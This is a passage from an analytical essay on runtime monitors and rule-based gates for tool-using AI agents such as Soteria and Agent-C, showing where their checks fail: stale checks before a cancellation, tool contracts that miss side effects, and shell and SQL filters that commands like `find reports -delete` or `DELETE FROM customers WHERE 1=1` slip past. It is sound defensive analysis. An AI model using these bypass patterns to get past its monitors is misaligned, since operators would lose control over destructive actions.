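A gate can use a fact that was true when it was read but is false when the tool runs. Suppose a customer's flight leaves at 14:10. At 14:02, the agent calls NoFlown, which returns "true". The customer then asks several questions about refunds, and the agent proposes a cancellation at 14:12. Soteria's rule requires an earlier check that returned "true", and the record contains one, so the monitor allows the cancellation.

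A gate that reads the database at 14:12 would block the cancellation if the airline has recorded the departure. The period of risk is much shorter with this gate, but the database could still change between the read and the cancellation. Agent-C has the same gap. Its developers assume that no other process changes the tools' state.

The airline could close the gap by moving the condition into the cancellation tool. The database would check the flight's status and cancel the reservation in one transaction, locking the record so no other program could change it in between. If the operator cannot change the tool, a rule could at least require the check to be less than a minute old.

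### What a contract leaves out

Soteria's contracts describe a tool's inputs and its reply. If the cancellation tool's reply shows that the reservation is still active, Soteria stops the run, but the tool has already acted. A tool that gives the expected reply and also changes something else would pass the check. For example, a contract for the Prisma command in the July incident could have described the command's reply correctly without covering the reset.

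Short contracts work best for tools that do one thing. A shell, which runs any command the agent types, can do almost anything its permissions allow. The effect depends on the command, the programs on the computer and the files they find. Soteria's rules for its Toolathlon tests therefore look for dangerous text in the command. One rule blocks commands that contain both "rm", the name of the Unix delete command, and one of the file endings .xlsx, .docx, .pdf or .csv. As published, it has some surprising results:

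- `rm settings.json` passes, although another rule stops the separate file-deletion tool from deleting .json files.
- `find reports -delete` passes, whatever files are in the folder.
- `python format.py sales.csv` fails, because the word "format" contains "rm".

A similar rule for databases requires every DELETE query to contain the word WHERE, which normally limits the deletion to certain rows. The query `DELETE FROM customers WHERE 1=1` satisfies the rule but deletes every customer, because the condition 1=1 is true for every row.

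A longer list of forbidden commands would catch these examples but not every program the agent could write. The operator could instead replace the shell with a few narrow tools, or run the shell in a container where it can change only one folder and has no network connection. The contract could then be that no command changes anything outside that folder. This holds as long as the container works, although commands could still damage the files in the folder.

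The container also helps ensure that the agent can affect the world only through a gate. Without a network connection, a script cannot change the airline's database directly, whereas a program could bypass the payments assistant's email tool.

### Finding the rules

Even if the facts are current and every call passes through the gate, the rule may not match the policy. The airline in τ²-bench pays 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. One Soteria formula requires the amount to be 100 or 50 dollars per passenger, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed. As published, neither connects the amount to the reason. Three passengers on a delayed flight should receive 150 dollars, but the formulas would also allow 300.

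Soteria's developers had a language model draft the rules from the policy, then checked the drafts. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 98 formulas across all of them. Agent-C's developers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set of retail rules, which gave the same scores as their handwritten ones when they tested both with Qwen3-8B. But Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Although that language differs from the ones used here, the result supports having people review the rules.

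Translating a policy can only produce rules for problems its writers anticipated. Hazard analysis instead starts from the harm and considers the whole system, including staff and other software. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the world states that could lead to them. They then ask whether each action could cause harm by happening when it should not, not happening, or happening at the wrong time.

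For example, one loss would be paying a passenger twice for the same delay, which could happen if a colleague at the airport paid before the passenger contacted the agent. None of Soteria's 24 airline rules covers this case. A suitable rule would have to check the database for earlier payments, because the colleague's payment is not in the record of the agent's calls. The analysis would also have to cover the case where the agent and the colleague pay at almost the same moment.

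Some of the facts these rules depend on become known only during the run, so a single approval at the start cannot cover them. An operator could divide the approval into three layers. For a cancellation, the functional layer would cover whether the tool meets its contract, which engineers can test before they deploy the agent. The user layer would cover whether the customer has asked to cancel this particular reservation, which becomes clear during the conversation. The operational layer would cover whether the flight has left, which the gate has to check when the agent makes the call. If the customer then chose a different reservation, the operator would need new user and operational approvals but could keep the functional one.
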